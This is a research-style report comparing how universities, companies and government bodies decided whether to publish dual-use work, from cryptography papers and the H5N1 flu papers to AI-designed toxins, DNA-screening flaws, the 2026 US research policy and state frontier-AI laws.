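Merkle's career comes close to an ideal test because it shows the same person in different settings. In 1977, when he was a student at Stanford, his papers displeased an NSA employee. According to Stanford Magazine, Hellman wrote a memo asking the university's lawyer for advice, in which he conceded that tight government control of codes had been enormously useful in the Second World War and then argued for public research. The university left the decision to the researchers, and the work came out on time. In 1989 a paper of Merkle's displeased the NSA itself, and his employer decided to delay its release.

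The type of organization, and specifically its ownership of the research, may explain the change. Universities do not usually claim the right to decide whether their researchers' papers appear, but Xerox did, and Merkle agreed that it should. But other things had changed too. The Stanford students received what looked like a legal threat, which made Hellman more determined, while Xerox heard only a preference. By 1989, eight years of voluntary review had also made it normal for cryptographers to listen to the agency. And Merkle needed publications more as a doctoral student than as an established researcher.

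Blaze's case suggests that ownership only partly explains how cautiously companies release research. AT&T owned Blaze's work just as Xerox owned Merkle's, but research managers at Bell Labs argued for publication and won, while Xerox's head of research defended delaying Merkle's. A company's form determines who has the right to stop a paper, but not whether they will want to.

### Government customers

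| Work | Who decided | What stayed back | For how long | Reason given | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor, Bell Labs | Bell Labs, after telling the military | Everything | December 1947 to June 1948 | Patents and military briefing | Business |
| Shannon's secrecy theory, Bell Labs | The government | The whole report | 1945 to 1949 | Classification | Government secrecy |
| M-209 attack, Bell Labs and Berkeley | The three authors | The whole paper | 1978 to 2015 | Harm to the NSA's work | Deference |
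| Clipper flaw, Bell Labs | Blaze, with managers' support | Nothing, after notice to the NSA | Weeks, cut short by a leak | Not surprising the agency | Openness with notice |
| Worm programs, PARC | The two authors | Nothing | None | None needed | Openness |
| Fast encryption, PARC | Xerox | Journal publication | Months, until Gilmore posted it | "Business decision" | Business, with some deference |

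None of the six cases is a clear example of a company withholding a result because it feared that criminals or enemies would misuse it. When danger was considered, either the government had raised it or the researchers had asked the government to judge it. Bell Labs and PARC published freely on subjects that no government agency was monitoring.

That gives government customers a possible hold over what companies publish, but it rarely works as a simple threat. In the M-209 case, the agency offered work instead of withdrawing it, and Morris understood that accepting would shape the rest of his career. Under its Clipper contract, AT&T withdrew a telephone with strong encryption and sold one with a way in for the police, though its own laboratory remained free to criticize the replacement. The government's greatest influence on AT&T was on its products, which a study of publications alone would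 miss.

Export law gave agencies another way to influence publication. The United States treated encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell one abroad. According to Xerox, Merkle's paper reached the government through this process, which gave the NSA an opportunity to object. A university group with no product to sell would not have needed to apply. In the same year, the NSA said it approved about 93 percent of the papers it screened under its voluntary program, but its preferences carry more weight with a company awaiting a licence than with an academic asked to change a manuscript.

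## Papers on dangerous pathogens

The NSA gained from secrecy because an unpublished attack could help it read other countries' messages. Governments have less to gain by hiding research on dangerous microbes. Officials who want to restrict such a paper usually fear that a terrorist will copy the work, or that a careless laboratory will repeat it and let the microbe escape. These papers are therefore a more direct test of caution about public harm than the papers from Bell Labs and Xerox.

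### Two bird-flu papers

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely spreads between people but often kills those it infects. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases, 357 of them fatal. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two university groups to study whether the virus could become more contagious. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Working separately, both groups produced forms of the virus that could spread between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people.

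Fouchier described the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to the American journal *Science*. Kawaoka sent one to the British journal *Nature*. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for the US Congress, explains that NIH had paid for both projects but did not know the results were dual-use until the researchers submitted the papers. The journals acted first. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, their editors saw that someone could use the results to make a weapon and asked the NSABB whether they should publish.

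The US government set up the NSABB in 2005, a few years after anthrax letters killed several Americans. It is a panel of experts in biology, security, law and other subjects, and it can only advise. It reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, according to the National Academies. The two H5N1 papers were the only ones it ever advised against publishing in full.

In that first vote, the board unanimously said the journals could publish the general conclusions, but not the experimental details and mutation data that would let someone repeat the work. It also urged the government to build a system for sharing those details with scientists and health officials who needed them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees both the board and NIH, passed the advice to the authors and editors and announced it on December 20, 2011. Both journals agreed to wait.

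A month later about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary pause in this kind of experiment. US agencies that did or funded such work joined in. The researchers meant the pause to be short, but according to Rappert it lasted a year. It gave governments time to discuss the research but applied to new experiments, not to the two finished papers.

In February 2012 the WHO brought together a small group of public health and flu experts, who disagreed with the NSABB. They wanted both papers published in full, once the WHO and others had prepared the public. They worried that restricting the results would make it harder to prepare for a pandemic. Countries share flu virus samples under an international agreement that promises them a share of the benefits, and some might stop if they could not see the results. The NSABB included security experts as well as biologists,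 which may partly explain why the two groups weighed the risks differently.

NIH then asked the authors to send revised manuscripts to the NSABB, which met again at the end of March. This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's. The board said it had seen clearer manuscripts, unpublished data about the disease and a classified security briefing, but did not say how much each had influenced its decision. The votes may have differed because Kawaoka's virus had not killed the ferrets and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, one of the six dissenters, wrote to NIH that a flawed review process had produced a flawed decision.

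HHS accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22, about nine months after the talk in Malta. The journals had delayed the papers and the authors had revised the text, but both papers still included the details that the NSABB had first wanted removed.

Both groups had submitted full papers, and Fouchier had spoken publicly about the work, before the NSABB asked for restraint. The editors and a government board caused the delay. This fits the view that university scientists are reluctant to hold back results, but the researchers also stopped their own experiments for a year, which no law required.

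### Why the choice was all or nothing

The NSABB had asked for something between secrecy and full publication, but US policy had no such option. NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan issued in 1985, bars restrictions on federally funded research unless the government classifies it or a statute allows them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), who both served on the NSABB during the dispute, describe the choice in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* as open publication or classification, with "nothing in between". Classification was impractical because the groups had done the work in unclassified laboratories, one of them in another country.

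The authors and journals could still have agreed to leave out the details. But scientists who monitor bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for, so someone would have had to share the details selectively. Nobody could quickly settle who would store the data, who would qualify to see it, what would stop a recipient from passing it on, or how it would cross borders. HHS began looking for a solution but had none when the NSABB met again.

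US export law created another obstacle to security review before publication. Companies and universities may need a licence to send technical information about certain pathogens abroad, and telling a foreign student in the United States can count as an export. Fundamental research that scientists normally publish is exempt, but Gottron and Shea explain that a university would lose the exemption if it accepted a security review before publication, and might then need licences to share the research with its own foreign students. A review that only protects patents or commercial secrets doesn't have this effect. The law therefore made it easier for a laboratory to delay a paper for commercial reasons than for security reasons.

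The government also had no power over the journals. In 2005, an HHS official had asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a forthcoming Stanford University study that modelled a terrorist attack on the US milk supply. The National Academy of Sciences delayed the paper, met officials to hear their concerns, and then published it unchanged in July, with a commentary by the academy's president.

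*Nature* voluntarily delayed Kawaoka's paper, but its editors said that outside advice did not bind them. They commissioned their own risk assessment, which favoured full publication, and then decided not to redact key findings or limit them to chosen readers in future. Philip Campbell, *Nature*'s editor, later told the National Academies that redaction prevents other scientists from checking and extending the work. He also doubted that a university given access to the withheld data could keep it confidential. *Science*'s editors, by contrast, supported an international system for sharing sensitive details with people who needed them. In this case, *Nature*, which belongs to a commercial publisher, opposed restriction more firmly than *Science*, which belongs to a nonprofit scientific society.

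### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier faced a further obstacle that Kawaoka did not. According to slides published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), the American debate surprised the Dutch government, which saw an export licence as its only way to control publication. It told Fouchier that he needed one to send the paper to an American journal. Fouchier at first refused to apply. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) gives the possible penalty for publishing without a licence as six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He applied under protest, and the minister for agriculture and foreign trade granted the licence on April 27, 2012 (CIDRAP, *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, 2012).

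Erasmus Medical Center then sued to establish that scientists do not need export licences to publish. In September 2013 a court ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would now need a permit too. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled the ruling without settling the question, holding that the lower court should not have heard the case because Fouchier had already applied for and received a licence.

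The two groups had the same kind of employer, the same funder and much the same discovery, but national law treated them differently. The Dutch government could have stopped the Dutch paper, while American law exempted the Wisconsin group's fundamental research. In the Dutch licence dispute, a university hospital used its lawyers to defend its scientists' right to publish, whereas Xerox had defended its own right to stop Merkle from publishing.

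### Public laboratories

The H5N1 scientists worked at universities, but laboratories closer to government had already faced similar decisions. In 2001, researchers at Australian public bodies, including the national science agency CSIRO, reported that while trying to develop a virus that would make mice infertile, they had modified a mousepox virus that unexpectedly killed mice, even vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and some readers worried that someone could similarly modify smallpox to resist its vaccine.

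Two committees had reviewed the experiment before it began and raised no concerns beyond routine containment. After getting the results, the researchers consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner. They saw no reason to suppress the findings, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. The head of CSIRO also asked the Australian government about publishing, and it did not object because the work did not break the treaty banning biological weapons. The *Journal of Virology* published the paper in full.

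The mousepox researchers had considered the danger and decided that warning others was safer. Seamark (2001), who headed the pest-control research centre behind the project, wrote in *Cutting edge* that the centre had chosen "total disclosure" despite expecting an angry reaction. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, report that the Australian government feared another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing what could happen. Two other scientists, from the same institution as one of the researchers, argued that the result was predictable and that the team should never have attempted the experiment. CSIRO later stopped giving interviews about the work and ended the project before it was complete.

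Lewis and colleagues also mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, destroyed their virus stocks and never published it. Nobody can tell how many of these stories are true or where the researchers worked. If they are true, any list of famous papers leaves out the most cautious decisions.

In October 2005 US government scientists published their reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rebuilt it with the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, an Agriculture Department poultry laboratory and Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York. *Science* urged the researchers to consult experts at the CDC and NIH, who favoured publication. Just before publication, the HHS secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the NSABB also examine the work.

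The board voted unanimously in favor of publication. According to CDC's *Researchers Reconstruct 1918 Pandemic Influenza Virus; Effort Designed to Advance Preparedness* (2005), the board thought other scientists needed the findings so they could check them and develop tests and treatments. It also suggested that the authors say more about the benefits to public health. *Science* printed an editorial in support but did not make the suggested changes to the paper. Its editor, Donald Kennedy, wrote afterwards that officials could advise a journal but could not forbid it to publish unless they classified the work.

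The government had paid for the 1918 influenza research and carried out much of it, so it was better placed to classify the results than it would be with H5N1, but it chose to publish everything. In *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, Fauci and Gerberding (2005) argued that the techniques were already available to anyone with the will and means to use them, and that the certain benefits far outweighed "any theoretical risks". Neither was neutral, since Julie Gerberding ran the CDC and Anthony Fauci ran an institute within NIH, which had helped pay for the work. The most prominent objection came from two technologists, Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, who wrote in the *New York Times* that scientific organizations should agree on limits for such publications, as the Foresight Institute reported.

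In 2013, researchers at California's state health department reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Because their tests suggested that existing antitoxins did not work against it, they asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence. The journal agreed to keep the sequence confidential until there was an antidote.

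Withholding the sequence may also have made people less safe. Without it, few laboratories could work on a treatment or check the original result. When other laboratories received the organism, they found that existing antitoxins neutralized the toxin. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary saying it would be unethical to impede competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". The commentary does not prove that the California group had such motives, but keeping the sequence gave the group an advantage over other researchers.

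### Horsepox and company money

David Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta synthesized horsepox, a relative of smallpox that nobody has detected in the wild since the 1980s. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine, funded the work, and its chief executive, Seth Lederman, co-wrote the paper. Evans described the work to a WHO advisory committee on smallpox research in November 2016, and Tonix announced it in a press release the following March. *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, after the publisher's dual-use committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

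Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. Later that year, *Horsepox* (Coyne, 2018) introduced a series of opposing opinions in a sister journal. Evans and a colleague defended the study, and the editor who had handled it also contributed. Two other contributors, Thomas Inglesby and Kevin Esvelt, had called for changes in how journals review and publish dual-use research.

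Tonix benefited from publicity because it had something to sell. By the time *PLOS ONE* had to decide whether to publish, the company had already announced that the synthesis had succeeded, so the journal could withhold only the details. Tonix's sponsorship gave the university another reason to publish, though a company sponsor might be expected to make a university more secretive.

### Two papers from companies

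Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small company in North Carolina that uses AI to look for new drugs. In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute that works on defence against chemical and biological weapons, invited it to speak at a conference about the misuse of new technology. To prepare, the company's scientists had their software design toxic molecules instead of medicines. It generated about 40,000 designs in under six hours. The scientists did not make any of the molecules.

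Two of the company's scientists described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, with one co-author each from the Spiez Laboratory and King's College London. They published the warning but withheld the molecules and important details of the system. They admitted that they had never thought about misuse of their software before the invitation. As at Bell Labs, someone from a government raised the danger first.

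The company withheld both its software and a list of poisons. The software was a commercial product that the company had good reason to protect anyway. The list had no obvious market, so withholding it is better evidence of caution. The paper drew wide attention, but its release caused no dispute like the one over H5N1, partly because making a toxic chemical is harder than having a computer suggest one.

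Microsoft's paper described a weakness in the software that companies making DNA to order use to screen for dangerous requests. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist there, found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software missed them. They approached Twist Bioscience, a DNA company. Another DNA company, Integrated DNA Technologies, confirmed the problem. Horvitz said on a Microsoft podcast that the team also "quietly shared" its early paper with a few trusted contacts, including some in government. The group spent two years testing the problem and developing fixes, which it distributed to DNA companies and other organizations before *Science* published the study in October 2025.

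Google and Graz had used the same procedure, coordinated disclosure, for Meltdown. The DNA companies already had a trade group of more than 40 members in 10 countries, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose chair co-wrote the paper. Fouchier and Kawaoka could not have followed this procedure because a flu virus has no manufacturer to issue a patch.

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the study, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The authors solved this by giving the sensitive data and software to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that considers each request and decides how much to share with that person. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that, to the company's knowledge, no leading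 journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement permanently.

Thirteen years earlier, the NSABB had asked the US government for much the same thing. The company's arrangement was easier to set up because it covered one paper whose authors wanted the restriction, and a private nonprofit could run it without a new government policy. Because the endowment is permanent, it is unclear when, if ever, the material will become public.

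### Were the companies more careful?

| Paper | Who made the final decision | Consulted before publication | What stayed back, and why | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 (Australian public bodies) | Authors and journal | Smallpox experts, Australian government | Nothing | Other scientists, including colleagues |
| Milk supply, 2005 (Stanford) | National Academy of Sciences | HHS | Nothing, after a short delay | HHS |
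| 1918 flu, 2005 (US government laboratories and a medical school) | Authors and journals | CDC, NIH, NSABB | Nothing | Kurzweil and Joy |
| H5N1, 2012 (Wisconsin) | *Nature* | NSABB, WHO group | Whole paper until May 2012, fear of misuse | NSABB at first |
| H5N1, 2012 (Erasmus) | *Science*, with a Dutch licence | NSABB, WHO group, Dutch government | Whole paper until June 2012, fear of misuse | NSABB at first, then six members |
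| Botulinum toxin, 2013 (California health department) | Authors and journal | Journal editors | Genetic sequence until an antidote existed, fear of misuse | Scientists who wanted to check it |
| Horsepox, 2018 (Alberta, with company funding) | *PLOS ONE* | WHO committee, publisher's dual-use committee | Nothing | Biosecurity researchers |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 (Collaborations Pharmaceuticals) | Authors and journal | Swiss government laboratory, King's College London | Molecules and system details, no end date, fear of misuse | No major dispute |
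| DNA screening, 2025 (Microsoft and partners) | Authors and *Science* | DNA companies, government contacts, IBBIS | Whole paper during repairs, then data and software with no end date, fear of misuse | *Science*, which found the first version too vague |

Both company papers left something out when they appeared, while only one of the other seven did. That looks like a large difference, but nine papers are very few. Suppose the kind of organization made no difference, and three of the nine papers were bound to leave something out. The chance that both company papers would be among those three is:

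3/9 × 2/8 = 1/12, or about 8 percent

Counting the two H5N1 papers as one case, because the same board reviewed them together, raises the chance to about 11 percent. This rough calculation also treats the nine papers as a fair sample, but they are well known because people argued about them.

The dates are a more serious problem, because all seven papers from other organizations appeared between 2001 and 2018 and both company papers appeared after 2021. The table therefore can't separate an effect of being a company from an effect of time. Time seems to have mattered at *Science*. In 2005 the journal printed the 1918 flu paper without the NSABB's suggested changes, but in 2012, well before Microsoft sent it a paper, its editors supported selective access to sensitive results. The NSABB's records can't separate the two effects either, because all six manuscripts it reviewed came from universities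 or government laboratories.

Caution was also easier for the companies because their papers were warnings about misuse, so they could make their main point without the dangerous files. The flu researchers thought the mutations themselves were the useful finding. The closest match to Microsoft's paper is the Stanford study of the milk supply, which also described a weak point in a defence. The National Academy of Sciences published the Stanford study in full over a government objection, while Microsoft waited for repairs before publishing. This comparison favours the company, but the papers were 20 years apart, and Microsoft already had long experience of handling software flaws.

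The companies also lost little by withholding information. Both groups still published in leading journals, and Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had a commercial reason to keep its software private. Tonix, which hoped to sell a vaccine, had more to gain from publicity. It issued a press release ten months before the journal article appeared, and its chief executive co-wrote one of the least restricted papers in the table.

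Microsoft clearly had money and contacts. It could ask DNA companies to test their systems and pay a nonprofit to control access indefinitely. The California researchers had no such arrangement in 2013, so withholding the toxin's sequence also kept it from people who might have checked their result sooner.

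## Rules that bind some organizations and not others

Microsoft chose to restrict its DNA-screening data, and the flu researchers chose to pause their experiments. Other decisions follow rules, many of which apply only to certain organizations. A university may publish everything because its funder's rules favor openness, and a company may run a risky experiment because no rule applies to it. If rules explain the differences, similar organizations should behave differently when a rule binds only one of them, and behavior should change when the rule changes.

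### Why American universities publish by default

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting militarily useful results from open university research. A National Research Council committee led by Dale Corson reported in 1982 that the benefits of openness outweighed this risk for most university research. It also described a small "gray area" in which limits short of classification made sense. A result fell into this area only if it had a military use, its field was moving quickly from basic science to applications, publication would give adversaries a short-term military benefit, and no country other than the United States and friendly countries already had the information.

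President Reagan's 1985 directive, NSDD-189, included no category between classified and unrestricted research, so the government could later only classify the H5N1 papers or leave them unrestricted. According to the National Academies, later administrations reaffirmed the directive after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again in 2010.

The directive limits the government but leaves researchers free to withhold what they like. A company can suppress any research it funds itself, and a professor can decide not to submit a paper. But an agency can usually only ask a university to withhold an unclassified result. A university that publishes in full is partly following its funder's default, so its decision is weak evidence of how much its scientists worried about harm.

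The Freedom of Information Act also treats universities and companies differently. It covers information that an agency holds but doesn't own, though agencies don't have to collect data that a researcher has kept. A university that sends a hazardous result to an agency for advice may make the result easier for strangers to obtain. Companies are better protected because one exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A basic finding with no market value is less likely to qualify, so the law may discourage universities from consulting the government before they publish.

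Export controls can have a similar effect. In a paper presented to the National Academies, lawyers Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin explained that posting a result on the internet can remove it from the Commerce Department's controls, however dangerous it is. They warned that stricter enforcement could lead researchers to post results this way to avoid security review. Extending the controls to privately generated research could also prompt free-speech lawsuits, although the government won the earlier cases, some narrowly.

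### Rules that follow federal money

The US government has mostly tried to manage dangerous biology through funding. Its 2012 and 2014 policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC) covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven types of experiment. Privately funded companies could ignore these policies. When an agency decided that a project was risky, it had to work with the researchers or their institution on a plan to reduce the danger, which could cover what to publish, when, and how widely. The policies did not aim to ban research or publication, and the main penalty for ignoring them was the possible loss of federal funds.

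In April 2012 the government rewrote the charter of the NSABB, whose advice had delayed the H5N1 papers, and removed the board's task of reviewing specific experiments.

In 2014, after more papers on altered flu viruses and a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. According to Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, the pause halted 21 projects, and the agency later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that it did not cover research in other countries or research with other funding. It also covered only experiments, so scientists could still publish results they already had.

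The 2017 framework that replaced the pause required HHS to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. According to the magazine Reason (2025), the review panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. A 2024 policy was meant to clarify which experiments needed this extra review, but it left funding agencies to identify them. Reason reports that the Trump administration suspended the policy before it took effect.

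In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to the University of Maine's *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025), NIH defined this as research that makes any potentially disease-causing infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in an article on the controversy, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), that agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the other paused projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

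### The 2026 policy and private laboratories

On July 20, 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The policy bars federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. Under this policy, the government could not have paid for the 1918 flu reconstruction. Agencies can fund borderline projects only after a single independent panel has reviewed them. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

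The policy's definition of a research institution includes universities, companies and government agencies. The requirements depend on who pays.

| Who does the experiment | Who pays for it | What the 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| A federal laboratory, university or company | The federal government | No dangerous gain-of-function work, and independent review of borderline projects |
| A university or company that receives other federal life-science money | A company, a foundation or itself | A yearly report to its main federal funder, but no ban |
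| A company or foundation laboratory with no federal money | Itself or a private backer | Nothing binding, though the government "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight |

If a company paid an American university to recreate an extinct virus, as Tonix paid the University of Alberta to make horsepox, the university would have to report the project but could go ahead. If the company did the work in its own laboratory without federal money, it would not have to report the project. The only penalty the government threatens for ignoring its guidance is that doing so may count against the company when it later seeks a federal grant or contract.

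The government admits that it needs a new statute to stop all such research. For now, an interagency working group will explore regulations, legislation or other measures for private laboratories. Officials can also influence private companies through rules for their customers. Starting in July 2027, scientists with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for its researchers. That gives DNA suppliers a reason to screen orders even if they have no federal grant, but it gives no such reason to companies that make their own DNA.

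The policy covers publication only briefly. It suggests that journals consider special review procedures for borderline papers, and it allows the required safety plans to include a warning to the publisher before submission. It also directs institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the security of research.

Its larger effect on publication comes from stopping experiments. The serious harms it lists can include an "information hazard", so the government could refuse to fund an experiment because the result would be dangerous to know. A university without that funding may never do the experiment, while a privately funded company could do it and decide for itself whether to publish. Universities might therefore publish fewer dangerous results even if their scientists were no more cautious than before.

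By late 2026 the policy had replaced the old rules, but agencies had not fully implemented it. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it issued its own requirements. Guidance was due within 120 days, by November 17. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed it as awaited.

Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict, depending on how agencies apply it.

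### Countries that regulate the laboratory

Britain and China rely less on funding conditions, and their rules also bind private laboratories that take no public money. Britain's Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 require any organization to notify the safety regulator, or get its consent, before riskier work with modified microbes. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires approval or registration for medium- and high-risk biotechnology research and allows only legally established organizations to do it.

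Both laws mainly govern experiments. In 2012 the Dutch government also restricted publication, when it required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the H5N1 paper to a journal. That requirement did not depend on who had funded the work, so a Dutch company would presumably have needed a licence for the same paper.

These differences make international comparisons difficult. An American company and an American university may face different rules for the same experiment, while a British company and a British university face much the same rules as each other. If companies and universities differed in how cautiously they release research in the United States but not in Britain, that would suggest that rules matter more than legal form. None of the surveys described earlier made that comparison.

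### Did the American rules change what scientists published?

The best evidence comes from journals, and it suggests that the rules had little effect. *Nature* had six papers in 2015 and 2016 that needed a technical assessment of their dual-use risk. Philip Campbell, its editor, told the National Academies that it had rejected none of them for that reason. The DURC policies and the funding pause were both in force at the time. Imperiale and Casadevall reported in 2018 that journals had almost always published gain-of-function papers in full. Editors usually asked for more detail about safety and security, which made the papers longer without removing anything dangerous, and often added an editorial on the work's scientific value.

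Tim Stearns, a biologist at Stanford, told the National Academies that few colleagues in a highly regarded department had heard of the NSABB or DURC, and that many assumed the regulations were for other people's research. This is one professor's impression, but it fits a 2008 survey in which few scientists had any experience of security review. A rule can't make scientists more careful about publishing if they don't think it applies to them. Even researchers who know the rules can post a paper on a preprint server, which publishes papers before peer review, so a careful journal no longer guarantees delay.

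The restrictions had clearer effects on funding and careers. Imperiale and Casadevall cite surveys suggesting that the long dispute may lead scientists in training to avoid this kind of virology. If so, universities will produce fewer risky papers, but for a reason unrelated to how they decide what to release.

Rules might also explain why for-profit workplaces in the 2024 survey were less likely than universities to review experiments that the DURC policy didn't cover. A university with federal money needs a review committee for the work the policy covers, and can easily send that committee other experiments. A company with no federal money would have to set one up. If so, a rule about some experiments made universities more careful about others, though still before the experiment and not at publication.

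Government laboratories may have a different advantage. Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter of Sandia National Laboratories, which does weapons research for the US government, told the National Academies that scientists' enthusiasm for their work can lead them to discount its risks. They thought this was less of a problem at laboratories like Sandia, where most researchers can see fuller information about threats. They were describing their own employer, but the point is plausible because university scientists usually can't see that information. Company staff with security clearances could see it, so this advantage too comes partly from rules about access rather than from being a government body.

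### State laws on frontier AI

American rules on the most advanced AI models depend on computing power and revenue instead of federal grants. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, it covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue.

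Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended version uses the same two thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Revenue for a "large" developer | More than $500 million, including affiliates | The same |
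| Universities | No exemption | Exempt if accredited and doing academic research |
| Nonprofits | No exemption | No general exemption, but the Empire AI research consortium is exempt |
| Link to the state | None stated | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

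The university exemption in New York has little practical effect for now because few universities could afford to cross the computing threshold. A rough calculation shows why. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it averages 40 percent of that speed, the number of chip-hours needed is:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

At $2 an hour, this would cost about $140 million for one model. If a university raised the money, California's revenue test wouldn't exempt it. Stanford and the University of California each take in billions of dollars a year, so they would count as large developers, while a start-up that trained the same model with investors' money might not.

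The RAISE Act could also treat nonprofits differently depending on their revenue. According to the National Law Review, the act as first signed based coverage on the cost of computing power, and Hochul replaced this test with one based on revenue. A nonprofit that spent a large donation on training a model could have been covered under the first test but may not be under the second if its annual revenue is low. A nonprofit that owns a large AI company would still be covered because its affiliates' revenue counts.

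Smaller frontier developers in California have some duties too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that all frontier developers must publish a report giving a model's release date, intended uses and general restrictions. Large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report the results of their risk assessments. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators weakened it in several ways. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. They also let developers keep risk assessments of models used only internally out of public view, although a state office receives confidential summaries.

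The California and New York laws require companies to release information about safety, but neither forbids the release of a dangerous model. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that New York's bill would originally have restricted the deployment of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but that Hochul and the legislature removed this provision during negotiations. The final law could still affect release indirectly, since a company may hesitate to break a safety framework it has published, though it can also write the framework to suit its existing plans.

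It will be hard to tell whether these laws make companies more cautious. Large AI companies had published safety frameworks before any state required them, so having a framework is weak evidence that the laws had an effect. New York's law will mostly apply to companies that California's already covers, which makes its start in January 2027 a poor before-and-after test. A better test would be whether developers just above $500 million in revenue delay or restrict their models more often than developers just below it that train models of similar size. There may be too few such companies for a firm answer.

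## GPT-2 and similar language models in 2019

No state law governed the release of AI models in 2019, so groups that built text-generating models decided for themselves what to release. Within a few months, several kinds of organization had models of roughly similar size, including OpenAI (a nonprofit laboratory that was adding a commercial arm), a university working with a nonprofit institute, several companies, and a few students. Their subject matter, timing and legal conditions were nearly the same, which is rare in dual-use research.

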